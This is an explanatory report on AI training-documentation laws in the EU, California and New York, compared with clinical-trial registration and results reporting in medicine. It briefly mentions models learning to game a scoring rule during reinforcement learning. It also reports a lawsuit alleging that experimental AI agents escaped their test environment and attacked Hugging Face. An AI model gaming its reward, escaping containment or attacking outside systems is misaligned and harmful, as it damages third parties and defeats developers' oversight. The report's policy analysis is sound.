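# Does mandatory documentation of training runs change what AI developers actually do?

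## What must AI developers write down about training, and what is that supposed to change?

A documentation mandate is a legal duty to record, file or publish specified facts about how a developer trained a model. The European Union has had one since August 2025 for general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots. California has two in force, and New York's takes effect on 1 January 2027. Legislators expect these laws to change conduct as well as provide information. An analysis of one of the Californian bills, written for the State Assembly, described transparency as the bill's means of ensuring safety and accountability. This assumes that developers who must describe their conduct will behave better than those who need not. The AI laws are too new to test the assumption on their own, but medicine and the social sciences have longer experience with similar duties and promises, mostly to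 register studies before the results are known.

### How developers train a model

An AI model is a program whose parameters, a very large number of adjustable values, determine how it turns an input such as a question into an output such as an answer. A training run is one continuous process of fitting those parameters to data with a given amount of computing power. It usually takes many runs to produce a released model.

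Developers begin by collecting data. They copy web pages, license archives, buy specialised material and generate synthetic text with other models, then remove duplicates and filter out unwanted material. At this stage they could record where each dataset came from, when and on what terms they obtained it, and what they filtered out. This takes minutes at the time, but the same facts can be very hard to reconstruct two years later, after staff have left and datasets have been merged.

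In the next stage, pretraining, the model receives a stretch of text and predicts the next word or word-fragment, and the training software adjusts the parameters slightly to make the correct prediction more likely. Over an enormous number of predictions, the model learns grammar, facts and considerable problem-solving skill. The software can automatically log most of this stage, including the settings, the computing power used, the error rate as it falls, and checkpoints, which are copies of the parameters saved at intervals.

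A pretrained model continues text but does not reliably follow instructions. Fine-tuning, which is further training on chosen examples, teaches it to respond in the form of a helpful answer. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts many tasks, a scoring rule grades the attempts, and training reinforces the behaviour that scored well. The model learns what the rule rewards, which may differ from what its designers wanted. A useful record would therefore include the rule and any changes the team made to it after seeing bad behaviour.

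Throughout development, developers try ideas in small runs and abandon many of them, measure checkpoints on benchmarks (fixed sets of questions with known answers), and probe for dangerous abilities. They then choose one of several candidate versions to release. The record could list every test with its settings and result, the abandoned runs, and who chose the released version and why. Developers have the least reason to volunteer this part of the record because it includes the failures.

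### What counts as bad practice

A developer might train on copyrighted books or personal information without permission and not disclose it. Test questions might also end up in the training data, either on purpose or because the developer copied a web page that contained them. The model can then recall answers instead of working them out, so its score overstates its ability.

Reporting only the best test results is less visible, but its effect is easy to calculate. Suppose a model averages 70 per cent on a benchmark, and its scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 2 points because of incidental details such as the wording of the instructions. A developer who tests ten times and publishes the highest score will on average report about 73, because the best of ten draws lies roughly one and a half standard deviations above the mean. The published score is a real result,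 and it misleads readers only because the other nine are missing.

Developers may also skip safety steps they have promised to take. In November 2026, California's attorney general sued OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, accusing it of doing this (Johnson, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree*). According to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, agents running on experimental OpenAI models attacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, for about two and a half days in July 2026. The state alleges that OpenAI left out or removed protections while experimenting, ignored or missed signs that agents were escaping the test environment, and failed to comply with its own internal policies. If the state's account is right, a record due only at release would have come too late, because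 the models were still experimental.

### What the laws require

The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act places its duties on the provider, broadly the company that puts a model on the European market. The European Commission's *Article 53*, which gives the official text, requires every provider of a general-purpose model to write technical documentation and keep it up to date. This is a detailed file on training, testing and evaluation results. The provider gives it on request to a national authority or to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules. Confidentiality rules then protect the file, and the public does not see it.

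*Annex XI*, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, lists the minimum contents of the documentation. The provider must describe the training methods and the main design choices, with the reasons and assumptions behind them. It must also describe the data's type and origin, how the company obtained and selected the data, how many data points there are, and how the company checked for unsuitable sources and detectable biases. The documentation must also cover computing power, training time and energy consumption. The provider owes all of this information only "as appropriate to the size and risk profile of the model".

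Providers must give firms that build products on the model a separate document about its capabilities and limits. They must also publish a "sufficiently detailed" summary of the training content, using a template from the AI Office. Providers who release a model's parameters and architecture under a free and open-source licence are exempt from the technical documentation and the document for other firms, but they must still publish the summary and have a copyright policy. These duties began on 2 August 2025, with special rules for models already on the market (European Commission, *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act*, 2024).

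Providers of models with systemic risk, whose high-impact capabilities could do serious damage across the European market, for instance to public health or security, have heavier duties. The European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* lists notifying the Commission, assessing and reducing risks, and reporting incidents. *Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models* (2024), a chart by the law firm Hogan Lovells, adds cybersecurity and adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave). These providers cannot use the open-source exemption. Their technical documentation must also cover evaluation criteria, metrics and results, and, where applicable, adversarial testing and adaptations such as fine-tuning.

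California's Assembly Bill 2013, signed in 2024, deals only with data and has no size threshold. It covers anyone who makes or substantially modifies a generative AI system for public use in the state, with exceptions for some security, aviation and defence systems. The text in AGORA's *California AB 2013 (AI Training Data)* (2024) lists twelve items for developers to post on their websites, including the sources or owners of the datasets, whether they contain copyrighted material or personal information, whether the developer bought or licensed them, and when the developer first used them. The law covers systems released since January 2022, and developers often assemble datasets over years, so the law firm Perkins Coie expected that some would have to compile their documentation retrospectively. According to a separate analysis for the California State Assembly, the bill was meant to help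 Californians make informed decisions about the AI systems they buy and use.

Senate Bill 53, from September 2025, covers a much smaller group. The text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, counting the original run and any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning. Its developer must publish a transparency report, but the basic requirements have little to do with training: a contact mechanism, the release date, supported languages, types of output, intended uses and restrictions. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. The bill defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute, in one incident, to more than 50 deaths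 or serious injuries or to more than $1 billion in damage, for example by helping to make weapons or escaping its developer's control.

The same large developers must write, publish and follow a "frontier AI framework" that describes how they set thresholds for dangerous capabilities, what protections they apply, and how they review them before release or extensive internal use. Each company writes its own rules, but the attorney general can seek a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation if it breaks them. Developers below the revenue cutoff also have reporting duties, although the statute's penalty clause does not cover them.

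New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act now closely follows California's model. DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), a law firm's summary of the amendments Governor Kathy Hochul signed in March 2026, describes the two states' definitions, frameworks and transparency reports as nearly identical. New York gives developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, while California gives them 15 days. New York's regulator, the Department of Financial Services, can write further rules, and penalties rise to $3 million for repeat violations.

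| Record | Who receives it | When the developer owes it |
|---|---|---|
| EU technical documentation | AI Office and national authorities, on request | Article 53 names no date for opening the file; the provider must keep it current |
| EU training-data summary | The public | For each general-purpose model on the EU market |
| AB 2013 data documentation | The public | Before each public release or substantial modification |
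| SB 53 frontier AI framework | The public | Standing document, with a review at least once a year |
| SB 53 transparency report | The public | Before or at release |
| SB 53 summary of risks from internal use | California's Office of Emergency Services, in confidence | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer sets |
| RAISE Act framework, report and internal-use summary | As in California, with the Department of Financial Services as regulator | As in California, from January 2027; any other schedule for the summary needs the regulator's agreement |
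| RAISE Act disclosure statement | Department of Financial Services | Before developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in New York |

None of these laws requires a developer to file a plan for a training run before the run starts. New York's disclosure statement comes before development, but it lists only the company's names, addresses, owners and contacts, and nothing about the model. A frontier AI framework may also predate a given run, but it describes general procedure, and a developer may change it as long as it publishes the new version with a justification within 30 days. Developers write the other documents during or after training. None of the lists includes an item for abandoned runs or for the number of attempts behind a test score.

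### Federal pressure on the state laws

The federal government has threatened to override the state laws but has not yet done so. President Trump issued an executive order directing federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that obstruct a "minimally burdensome national standard", and DWT considers the Californian and New York statutes prime targets. Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard* reports that two House members, one from each party, released a draft in June 2026 that would bar states from making or enforcing laws on AI model development for three years. It would also require large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks. In September, Stan's (2026) *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* described a Senate draft that would also override state AI laws. Neither draft appears to have become law by early December 2026.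 Under one of its own clauses, SB 53 does not apply where federal law pre-empts it.

California went further in September 2026, when Governor Gavin Newsom signed two bills on AI auditing. One sets criteria for designating independent verification organisations, and the other creates a state registry of AI auditors by 2029, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). Later that month, Newsom ordered state agencies to develop AI safety regulations, according to Kuang's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans after rejecting a tougher law* (2026).

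### How a record might change conduct

A record can commit a developer in advance. A company that has published a danger threshold and the tests it will run cannot quietly raise the threshold once a new model has crossed it. The framework required by SB 53 comes closest to this kind of commitment, because a company that breaks its framework violates the law. But the company writes the framework itself, and if it promises vaguely to do "appropriate" testing, a court would have very little to enforce.

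A record can also help other people detect wrongdoing later. An author who finds a model reproducing her novel can look up what the developer declared about copyrighted data, and a false written statement is easier to prove than an undocumented practice. Developers who expect such comparisons may avoid the practice in the first place. This works only if someone has independent evidence and can get the record, which can be difficult. In California's suit against OpenAI, the attorney general complains that the company answered subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen external communications. SB 53 tries to make more evidence available by protecting employees in risk-related jobs who report violations.

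Keeping records might change what developers do even if no outsider reads them, because managers may look more closely at what they sign. An engineer who has to write down the reason for a design choice may discover that there is none, and an executive whose name goes on a safety assessment has reason to ask whether anyone ran the tests. The EU's requirement to document reasons and assumptions could have this effect, as could SB 53's requirement that anonymous internal warnings go to a large developer's officers and directors at least once a quarter. However, SB 53 does not require a named executive to certify the transparency report, and a legal team could assemble one from existing documents without anyone reconsidering a decision.

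Which of these effects a law can have depends on when the documentation is due. Advance commitment requires a record that exists before the run, and managers' attention helps most while engineers can still change course. Later detection can work with a document written at release, though the document will be worse because of the delay. Current laws mostly set their deadlines at release, so they rely on detection more than their supporters tend to acknowledge.

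### What to measure

Box-ticking means that developers meet the letter of a documentation duty without changing what they do. To recognise it, an investigator has to ask separately whether developers file the records, whether the records are informative and true, and whether developers' conduct changes.

Filings are easy to count where the documents are public. Judging their quality is harder, because a filing can be accurate and still give the reader almost no information. AB 2013, for example, requires a "high-level summary" and lets developers give the number of data points in general ranges. Checking whether a filing is true requires a source other than the developer.

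Conduct is the hardest to measure because researchers must compare what developers do with what they did before the law, or with what similar developers do outside its reach. If conduct doesn't change, a company may have treated the documentation as a formality, or it may already have been careful and had nothing to correct. Some changes would also be unwelcome. A developer that must summarise its risk assessments could carry out fewer of them, and one just above a computing threshold could train slightly below it. Early filings under the AI laws provide evidence mainly on the first two measures, while medical researchers have had long enough to collect evidence on all three.

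## When medicine made reporting compulsory, did researchers file?

Whether people file at all is the easiest of the three measures to check, and medicine has about twenty years of data on it. The data cover clinical trials, which test drugs, devices or other treatments on people. A 1997 US law told the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the government's medical research agency, to set up a public database of trials, and its National Library of Medicine opened ClinicalTrials.gov in February 2000. According to Califf, Cutler and colleagues (2025), in *The importance of ClinicalTrials.gov in informing trial design, conduct, and results*, the site's original purpose was to give patients, especially the seriously ill, readable information about trials they might join. The 1997 law gave the authorities no significant means of enforcement, according to *Transforming Clinical Trial Results Reporting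 in the United States*, a report by the campaign group Universities Allied for Essential Medicines (UAEM).

### The journals' rule and the legal duty

Medical journals acted before Congress did. From 2005 the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors required researchers to register a trial before enrolling the first participant if they wanted to publish it in a member journal (*Results and Outcome Reporting In ClinicalTrials.gov, What Makes it Happen?* describes the rule). Registration means entering a study in a public database with its design and planned outcomes. Deborah Zarin and colleagues at the National Library of Medicine counted 13,153 registered studies in May 2005 and 22,714 in October, a rise of 73 per cent in five months. Part of the rise came from trials already under way, which also had to be registered to be published in those journals.

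A journal can easily refuse a paper. An editor checks the registration number and its date, and if the number is missing or the date is too late, the author cannot fix the problem. Nobody has to prove a violation to a judge. But the rule does not affect researchers who do not intend to publish, and it does not require anyone to post results. Some late or unregistered trials also get published. *Registration and reporting of clinical trials affiliated with California universities* followed 1,091 trials that finished between 2014 and 2017. Researchers had registered 698 of them (64 per cent) in advance, and journals had published articles on 750, so at least 52 of the published trials had not been registered in advance.

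In 2007, Congress passed the Food and Drug Administration Amendments Act (FDAAA), which requires a trial's sponsor, usually the company or university that runs it, to register the trial and later submit summary results and data on side effects. UAEM presents the law as a response to cases such as Vioxx, a painkiller whose maker, Merck, did not disclose that it harmed the heart. UAEM attributes 38,000 US deaths to the drug. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and the NIH enforce the law. Results are generally due within a year of the primary completion date, when researchers collect the last data for the trial's primary outcome, the one result chosen in advance for judging the trial.

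According to the law firm King & Spalding's guide, *FDA Reminds Sponsors and Researchers to Disclose Clinical Trial Results to ClinicalTrials.gov* (2026), the law covers controlled studies of FDA-regulated products with a link to the United States, such as a study site there. Small early safety studies of drugs (phase 1) and feasibility studies of devices are exempt. Sponsors can postpone reporting results for up to two years while they seek approval for a product, or ask for more time for good cause. The law lets sponsors register a trial up to 21 days after the first participant enrols, which is looser than the journals' rule.

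Regulators spelled out these duties in a final rule that took effect on 18 January 2017, with compliance due by 18 April. The rule gave sponsors criteria for deciding whether a trial is covered, extended the reporting of results to unapproved products, and made each sponsor name one responsible party. The law was by then ten years old, and for much of that time many sponsors could plausibly say they were unsure what it required of them.

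Califf and colleagues report an FDA estimate that fewer than 15 per cent of registered studies begun between January 2017 and January 2023 appear to fall under the US law's requirements. Researchers registered the rest for other reasons, including journals' policies, funders' conditions and other countries' laws. The estimate does not separate these reasons, but it suggests that the threat of an American fine is unlikely to explain most of the registry's growth to more than 500,000 studies by July 2024.

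### How many sponsors reported results

Early compliance with the results requirement was about one trial in five, according to *The TrialsTracker*, a 2016 paper by researchers who built an automated monitor of unreported trials. Compliance was better but still poor in the first full assessment under the final rule, *Compliance with Legal Requirement to Report Clinical Trial Results on ClinicalTrials.Gov* (DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre, 2020). The study covered 4,209 trials that were due to report. It left out trials with permission to delay and counted results as submitted even if the National Library of Medicine was still reviewing them. Sponsors met the one-year deadline for 1,722 trials (41 per cent), and by September 2019 they had submitted results for 2,686 (64 per cent).

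Companies reported more often than universities and other non-commercial sponsors, at rates of 50 and 34 per cent according to Fierce Biotech's *More than half clinical trials still hidden from public view*. This weakens the theory that commercial secrecy explains most of the missing reports, although the trials companies leave unreported may still be the ones that matter most to them. DeVito and colleagues found no improvement over time and thought weak enforcement was the likely cause.

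Six years later, the FDA (2026) announced that 29.6 per cent of trials highly likely to fall under the law had no results on the registry. That suggests modest progress from 36 per cent in 2019, but the two figures are not strictly comparable because, as King & Spalding note, the FDA did not disclose the period it examined. Its figure also leaves out sponsors who filed late, so it does not show how many met the deadline. The figure is hard to reconcile with what the FDA (2024) told UAEM in February 2024, that more than 430 inspections since 2017 had found few instances of noncompliance, though the inspected sponsors were probably not representative of the rest.

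Europe's Clinical Trials Regulation, which took effect in 2022, requires sponsors to post results within a year of a trial's end on a registry called the Clinical Trials Information System (CTIS). The first compliance study, which its lead author Bruckner describes in *Half of clinical trials of medicines in Europe violate new transparency law*, covered the 234 trials whose results were due. Sponsors of 116 trials reported on time, 20 reported late, and 98 published no substantive results.

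| Trials | Number due | Results on time | Results at any time |
|---|---|---|---|
| US, to September 2019 (DeVito and colleagues) | 4,209 | 41% | 64% |
| US, announced April 2026 (FDA) | Not published | Not published | About 70% |
| EU, first trials due on CTIS (Bruckner) | 234 | 50% | 58% |

Bruckner's team also opened the files and found 47 supposed results documents that omitted data for a primary outcome, the number of participants, or both. In some cases the team could not tell whether the trial had recruited any patients. Sponsors could upload almost any PDF because regulators did not check the contents. A count of uploads would have missed this box-ticking. In the United States, the National Library of Medicine reviews submissions before it accepts them, often over several rounds. *European Medicines Agency takes rapid action on missing clinical trial results*, published by TranspariMED,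 the campaign group Bruckner founded, puts the cost of these reviews at up to $14.5 million a year.

### Letters and no fines

If the FDA suspects a violation of the reporting law, it sends the sponsor a pre-notice asking for voluntary correction. If the sponsor does not correct the violation, the agency can issue a formal notice of noncompliance, and after another 30 days without a correction, it can seek a fine. The statute allows up to $10,000 a day. Inflation adjustments have raised the maximum to $14,724, according to Keyes, Reynolds and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the current landscape of clinical trials registration and results reporting policies*.

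The FDA has rarely gone beyond the pre-notice. *Results May Vary, But Reporting Shouldn't* (Wicks and Clissold, 2026) reports that by April 2026 the agency had sent 232 pre-notices since 2013 and 8 formal notices since 2021. The first formal notice went to Acceleron Pharma, 14 years after Congress passed the law. *FDA issues noncompliance letters to 2 biotechs over lack of trial data* (Russo, November 2026) reports that the agency sent letters to two more companies, Duchesnay and Addex, in October.

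The FDA does not appear to have fined anyone. *The TrialsTracker* recorded no fine up to 2016, and the agency told UAEM that it had not pursued one by December 2023. The table of notices on its *ClinicalTrials.gov* page still had an empty penalty column in July 2026. In its 2024 letter, the agency explained its reluctance by saying that it would have to assemble evidence and witnesses and prove the violation before an administrative law judge, and that the sponsor could then appeal to a departmental board and then to a federal court. Even a pre-notice takes staff time, because software can't reliably identify which trials the law covers and someone has to read confidential files.

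Yet the letters seem to work. In April 2023 the FDA and NIH told a member of Congress that more than 90 per cent of pre-notice recipients, and every recipient of a formal notice, had submitted the missing information. The FDA had sent 92 pre-notices by that February. Without a comparison group, we can't tell how many recipients would have filed anyway. The FDA also chooses whom to write to, and it has closed some cases because the company no longer existed. Still, such a high response rate among sponsors who had already missed a deadline is hard to explain as coincidence.

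The response to the letters also bears on why results go missing. Marty Makary, then the FDA's commissioner, accused companies of suppressing unfavourable results. Wicks and Clissold, lawyers who advise sponsors, mostly see missed deadlines, staff turnover and confusion over who is responsible. Two lawyers at Hogan Lovells told Al-Faruque (2026), in *FDA nudges sponsors, researchers to publish trial results*, that many sponsors may not know about the duty to report. These lawyers have clients to protect, but a sponsor determined to hide a result would probably not file because of a letter that carries no penalty. Forgetfulness or low priority fits most recipients better. The evidence is weaker for the thousands of sponsors who never got a letter.

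UAEM asked the FDA in 2023 to send at least 250 pre-notices a year. The agency refused to commit to a number, saying it had to weigh this work against other uses of its inspectors. It agreed to publish the letters and put them all online in December 2023. The FDA sent 92 pre-notices in the decade to February 2023, then 140 in roughly the next three years.

On 30 March 2026 the FDA took a broader approach and sent reminders to more than 2,200 companies and researchers about more than 3,000 trials. The reminders came before any pre-notice and asked for voluntary compliance. If they worked as well as pre-notices, sponsors would have filed results for some 2,700 trials, but the FDA does not appear to have published the actual number. A mass reminder may well be less effective than a letter that names a trial staff have already examined.

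The NIH can also enforce reporting by withholding grants. In 2022 the inspector general of the US health department checked 72 NIH-funded trials and found results late or missing for more than half, while the NIH went on funding researchers who had not reported. UAEM counts only two cases in which the NIH withheld money. After the audit, the NIH told senators that it had added a check to stop new awards until researchers resolved overdue filings. Like the journals' method, this makes the record a condition of something the researcher wants. The FDA could do something similar with product approvals, but it told Congress that missing results would not block an approval. UAEM disputes that reading of the rules.

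European regulators started with reminders too. On 15 June 2026, after Bruckner's study, 20 health groups wrote to the European Medicines Agency, which runs CTIS. The agency replied on 2 July with its *Joint response from European Medicines Regulatory Network* (2026), which listed direct email notifications to sponsors, a tool that tracks results for each member state, and a promise to publish the number of trials with results by the end of the year. It did not offer to check the contents of uploaded files. National authorities can impose fines, but Prescrire's *Will clinical trial registries finally contain all results?* (2026), an editorial in a French drug bulletin, reports that they rarely do. Among French trials completed in 2021, 69 per cent of private-sector trials had results in a registry within three years, compared with 21 per cent of public-sector trials.

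### The expected cost of a missed deadline

A sponsor that leaves a trial unreported for a year faces, on paper, a fine of 365 × $10,000, or $3.65 million. Whether that deters anyone depends on the chance of having to pay it. Take the 8 formal notices issued by April 2026 and the roughly 3,000 trials in the FDA's reminders, and assume that every formal notice ends in the full fine. The chance is then 8 in 3,000, about 0.27 per cent, and the expected fine is

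$3,650,000 × 8/3,000 ≈ $9,700.

The same calculation with the inflation-adjusted maximum gives about $14,300. Either amount is small compared with the cost of running a trial, and could be less than a sponsor would spend preparing the results.

The assumptions also overstate the risk of a penalty. The FDA issued those 8 notices over five years, so the annual risk is lower still, and no notice has led to a fine so far. A sponsor can also avoid the daily penalty entirely, because it applies only if the violation remains uncorrected 30 days after the formal notice, according to FDA training slides. A sponsor could therefore wait for the notice and then file. Because the daily penalty depends on a formal notice, UAEM's claim that the government has failed to collect $46 billion in fines is wrong as a statement of what sponsors owe. The FDA had issued only five formal notices when UAEM made the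 claim, and these could not have produced anything near that sum.

To make the threat serious by raising the expected fine to $100,000, the FDA would have to impose the full $3.65 million on about 82 of every 3,000 offenders. That is ten times as many cases as it has taken even as far as the formal notice, and each could involve a hearing and appeals.

So the expected fine cannot explain why sponsors of about 70 per cent of covered trials report. Some no doubt feel they owe it to the patients who took part. Others may react to the size of the fine without considering how unlikely it is, as legal departments often do. Keyes and colleagues describe university administrators citing each year's inflation adjustment to remind researchers of the penalties. They say the effect of actual fines is unknown because the FDA has not yet imposed one.

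### Publishing the names

Outsiders can put pressure on sponsors without the power to fine them, because the registry is public and the deadlines can be worked out from dates in it. *Who's sharing their clinical trial results?*, a site run by the Bennett Institute for Applied Data Science at the University of Oxford, tracks reporting under the US law. It lists how many days each trial is overdue, ranks sponsors, and compares the fines the government could have imposed with those it has collected. The institute was still updating it weekly in November 2026. Once the software exists, each update takes very little work, whereas a member of FDA staff has to review the trial for every pre-notice.

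There is some evidence that publicly naming institutions improves their compliance. The health news site STAT published compliance figures for 40 named institutions, and Keyes and colleagues cite a 2020 follow-up that found large gains at those institutions. In 2019 UAEM examined 40 leading US research universities and found that 27 were breaking the law, with results missing for 140 trials, or 31 per cent. By its 2021 review, compliance had risen from 16.7 per cent to 100 at Columbia University and from 30 to 100 at Northwestern.

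UAEM credits public pressure and federal oversight, but it had no comparison group. During those years, universities were still adjusting to the final rule, and in December 2018 researchers filed a lawsuit, which they won, over results missing from trials conducted between 2007 and 2017. UAEM also chose Columbia and Northwestern as success stories, and institutions that start near the bottom have the most room to improve.

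Universities did change how they handle reporting, which the rankings alone did not show. In 2023, Keyes and colleagues surveyed 249 US academic organisations that had answered a similar survey in 2016–17, and 162 replied. The share with a policy on reporting results had risen from 35 to 68 per cent, and median staffing for registry work had grown from 0.08 to 0.5 of a full-time post. Johns Hopkins University reported significant improvements after it hired three people and adopted a formal policy. These are self-reports from the administrators who do the work, and those who had neglected it were perhaps less likely to reply. But they fit the view that most results were missing because nobody was responsible for reporting them. A letter or a bad ranking can prompt a university to assign that responsibility.

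The newest campaign produced much less. UAEM used the Oxford tracker to identify 39 sponsors with significant noncompliance and pressed them to report. In UAEM's *FDAAA 801 Compliance Outreach and Impact Analysis* (2026), compliance among these sponsors rose by an average of 2.17 per cent between December 2025 and March 2026. Several institutions improved notably, while others stagnated or declined. Three months is a short time to prepare overdue results, so the final effect may be larger. Sponsors who care about their reputation had also probably responded to earlier rankings, which would leave later campaigns with those who care less.

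European campaigners do not yet have an official version of this tool. The European Medicines Agency's planned reports will count trials with published results, and its new monitoring data go to national regulators. TranspariMED wants a public dashboard that shows which companies and national agencies are behind, and suspects that some agencies would rather not make their own performance public.

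## Did registration change what trials found?

A sponsor can register a trial and post its results on time but still mislead readers by waiting to see the data before choosing which result to call the main one. Preregistration (registering a study before it starts or before anyone sees the data) makes this harder because the public entry already names the primary outcome. The journals' 2005 rule required preregistration, and the US law comes close, allowing registration up to 21 days after a trial starts.

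Researchers usually call a result statistically significant if its p-value is below 0.05. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one if the treatment had no effect, so a useless drug will still produce a significant result on any one outcome about 5 per cent of the time. Suppose a team measures ten independent outcomes and the drug affects none of them. The chance that at least one of them comes out significant is

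1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.40.

Half of these flukes go against the drug. The chance of at least one in its favour is 1 − 0.975¹⁰, or about 22 per cent, compared with 2.5 per cent for a team that has to name one outcome in advance. Real outcomes overlap (a patient who dies of a heart attack counts towards several), which lowers the figure. But a team can also merge several outcomes into a composite, leave out some patients, or change the statistical method. Trying several analyses and reporting the one that reaches significance is called p-hacking. Selective reporting means publishing the favourable results and leaving out the others.

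If preregistration curbs these habits, fewer trials should succeed, for example, and fewer p-values should fall just under 0.05.

### Large heart trials before and after 2000

The most striking difference comes from heart research. *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) covers large trials of drugs and dietary supplements that the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute funded between 1970 and 2012. Each trial cost more than $500,000 a year in direct funding, and its primary outcome was a cardiovascular risk factor, disease or death. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57 per cent) found a significant benefit on the primary outcome, compared with 2 of the 25 (8 per cent) published from 2000 on. None of the earlier trials had registered on ClinicalTrials.gov before publication, and all of the later ones had.

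Kaplan and Irvin also found that in 12 of the 25 later trials, a cardiovascular measure other than the primary outcome showed a significant benefit. If those teams had been free to choose their headline result afterwards, nearly half could have announced a success, which is not far from the earlier rate. There is no matching count for the earlier trials, and some of the 12 results could be flukes, because large trials measure so many things. Still, this is the paper's most direct sign that something held researchers to their primary outcome.

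The paper addresses several other explanations for the drop in the success rate. Later trials did not face tougher comparisons, since about 60 per cent of trials used a placebo in both periods. Industry was involved in 23 of the 25 later trials, which should have made success more likely. Unpublished failures can't explain the drop either, because the institute's large trials are nearly always published, and hiding failures would raise the success rate.

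The earlier trials' higher success rate doesn't seem to be explained by easier targets. Ten of the 17 early successes did concern intermediate measures such as blood pressure, weight or the narrowing of an artery, which are easier to shift than deaths. But in a rough sort of the outcomes that Kaplan and Irvin list, success also fell among trials judged mainly on deaths, heart attacks, strokes and similar events, from 7 of 14 before 2000 to 1 of 21 afterwards.

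The drop looks real, but whether the registry caused it is much less clear, because all the later trials were registered and none of the earlier ones were. Other things changed around the same time. The institute took a direct part in nearly 80 per cent of the later trials, while outside investigators had initiated most of the earlier ones. Reporting standards also tightened, with 17 per cent of the earlier papers and 56 per cent of the later ones including a diagram accounting for participants at each stage. Ordinary heart care improved too, so a new treatment had less to add, and Kaplan and Irvin accept that this could explain part of the trend.

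A bigger problem is that 18 of the 25 later trials on Kaplan and Irvin's own list first received funding before 2000, when the registry opened. Only 1 of those 18 found a benefit, compared with 1 of the 7 funded from 2000 on, so the success rate had already fallen sharply among trials that began before the registry existed. Kaplan and Irvin counted a trial as registered if its entry appeared before the results were published, which could be years after the trial began. The teams on the older trials may still have registered before they saw any results, which would have been enough to fix the primary outcome. But two of these trials were published in 2000, so their researchers had a few months at most to do so. Kaplan and Irvin say that their design does not allow conclusions about cause.

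### P-values on either side of the line

The economists Christian Decker and Marco Ottaviani compared trials within the registry instead of comparing eras. Their 2023 paper, *Preregistration and Credibility of Clinical Trials*, used 4,810 phase 2 and phase 3 drug trials, which are run before approval. These trials had reported 10,120 exact p-values for primary outcomes. Decker and Ottaviani counted a trial as preregistered if its sponsor had submitted the first entry by the day the trial started, which made 3,604 trials preregistered and 1,206 late.

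The researchers converted each p-value into a z-score, which measures how many standard errors a result is from "no effect". A p-value of 0.05 corresponds to a z-score of 1.96. There is no natural break at that value, so across thousands of honestly reported trials, the frequency of scores should change smoothly around it. A density test checks this by estimating the frequency curve separately on each side of 1.96 and comparing the two heights at that point.

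In the trials registered late, the density of results was 54 per cent higher just above the significance line than just below it. The preregistered trials had no significant jump. Secondary outcomes, which matter much less for a drug's approval, showed no jump in either group. Most of the jump came from trials registered after more than a tenth of their duration had passed, as one would expect if the extra time let sponsors adjust their results.

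Such a jump could arise because teams rework an analysis until the result is statistically significant, or because sponsors leave out results that aren't. Decker and Ottaviani say their methods can't reliably tell these apart. Sponsors could also wait for the results and register only the trials that succeeded. In *Research Registries*, Abrams, Libgober and List (2020) built a model in which researchers are tempted to register late because they can then leave disappointing trials unregistered. They also found signs of deliberate delay in the American Economic Association's registry of experiments, where 98 of the 319 lead investigators with more than one trial had registered several of them late, on dates more than three months apart. If drug sponsors do the same, earlier registration would reveal failed trials without changing how anyone analyses data.

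The smooth curve for preregistered trials does not show that their sponsors stuck to one outcome. A team that always features the best of its ten outcomes would also produce a smooth curve, because the highest of ten scores varies smoothly. The density test can detect teams that stop once their result crosses the significance threshold, but not the cherry-picking in the calculation above.

#### Comparing trials from the same sponsor

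A more basic objection is that careful sponsors may both register on time and report honestly. The jump would then reflect differences between sponsors, not an effect of registration. Preregistered trials did differ in other ways, as they were more likely to have an independent committee monitoring the data (58 per cent, compared with 46 per cent of trials registered late) and to keep patients and investigators from knowing who received the drug.

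Decker and Ottaviani dealt with this by using a caliper test, which takes only the results in a narrow window around the significance threshold and measures the share on the significant side. Their main window ran from 1.76 to 2.16, which corresponds to p-values between about 0.08 and 0.03, and contained 1,033 results. The significant share was 63.3 per cent in trials registered late and 8.6 percentage points lower in preregistered trials. Adjusting for monitoring committees, blinding, the treated condition and the start year hardly changed the gap, and none of the other safeguards had a comparable association with the results.

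They then added sponsor fixed effects, comparing each sponsor's preregistered trials only with the same sponsor's late ones. This removes any lasting difference between companies in honesty or money. A gap of 10 to 12 points remained, depending on the other adjustments, but it was now statistically significant only at the looser 10 per cent level.

It also depends on the width of the window. The table shows how much lower the significant share was among preregistered trials.

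| Window around 1.96 | Results in window | Gap, all trials | Gap, within the same sponsor |
|---|---|---|---|
| ± 0.05 | 254 | 8.7 points | 6.0 points |
| ± 0.10 | 512 | 6.8 points | 0.2 points |
| ± 0.15 | 786 | 9.0 points | 10.3 points |
| ± 0.20 | 1,033 | 8.6 points | 9.9 points |
| ± 0.25 | 1,327 | 6.8 points | 5.9 points |
| ± 0.30 | 1,585 | 4.6 points | 3.5 points |

Within sponsors, the gap is statistically distinguishable from zero in only two of the windows, ± 0.15 and ± 0.20, and only at the 10 per cent level. At ± 0.10 it disappears, and with further adjustments it changes sign. Some of this variation is to be expected, because narrow windows hold few results and wide ones pick up real differences between the drugs. But Decker and Ottaviani chose ± 0.20 after looking at the density test and the histograms of the raw data, which is the kind of freedom that preregistration is supposed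 to remove. They published all the alternatives, so readers can see how much the result depends on the choice.

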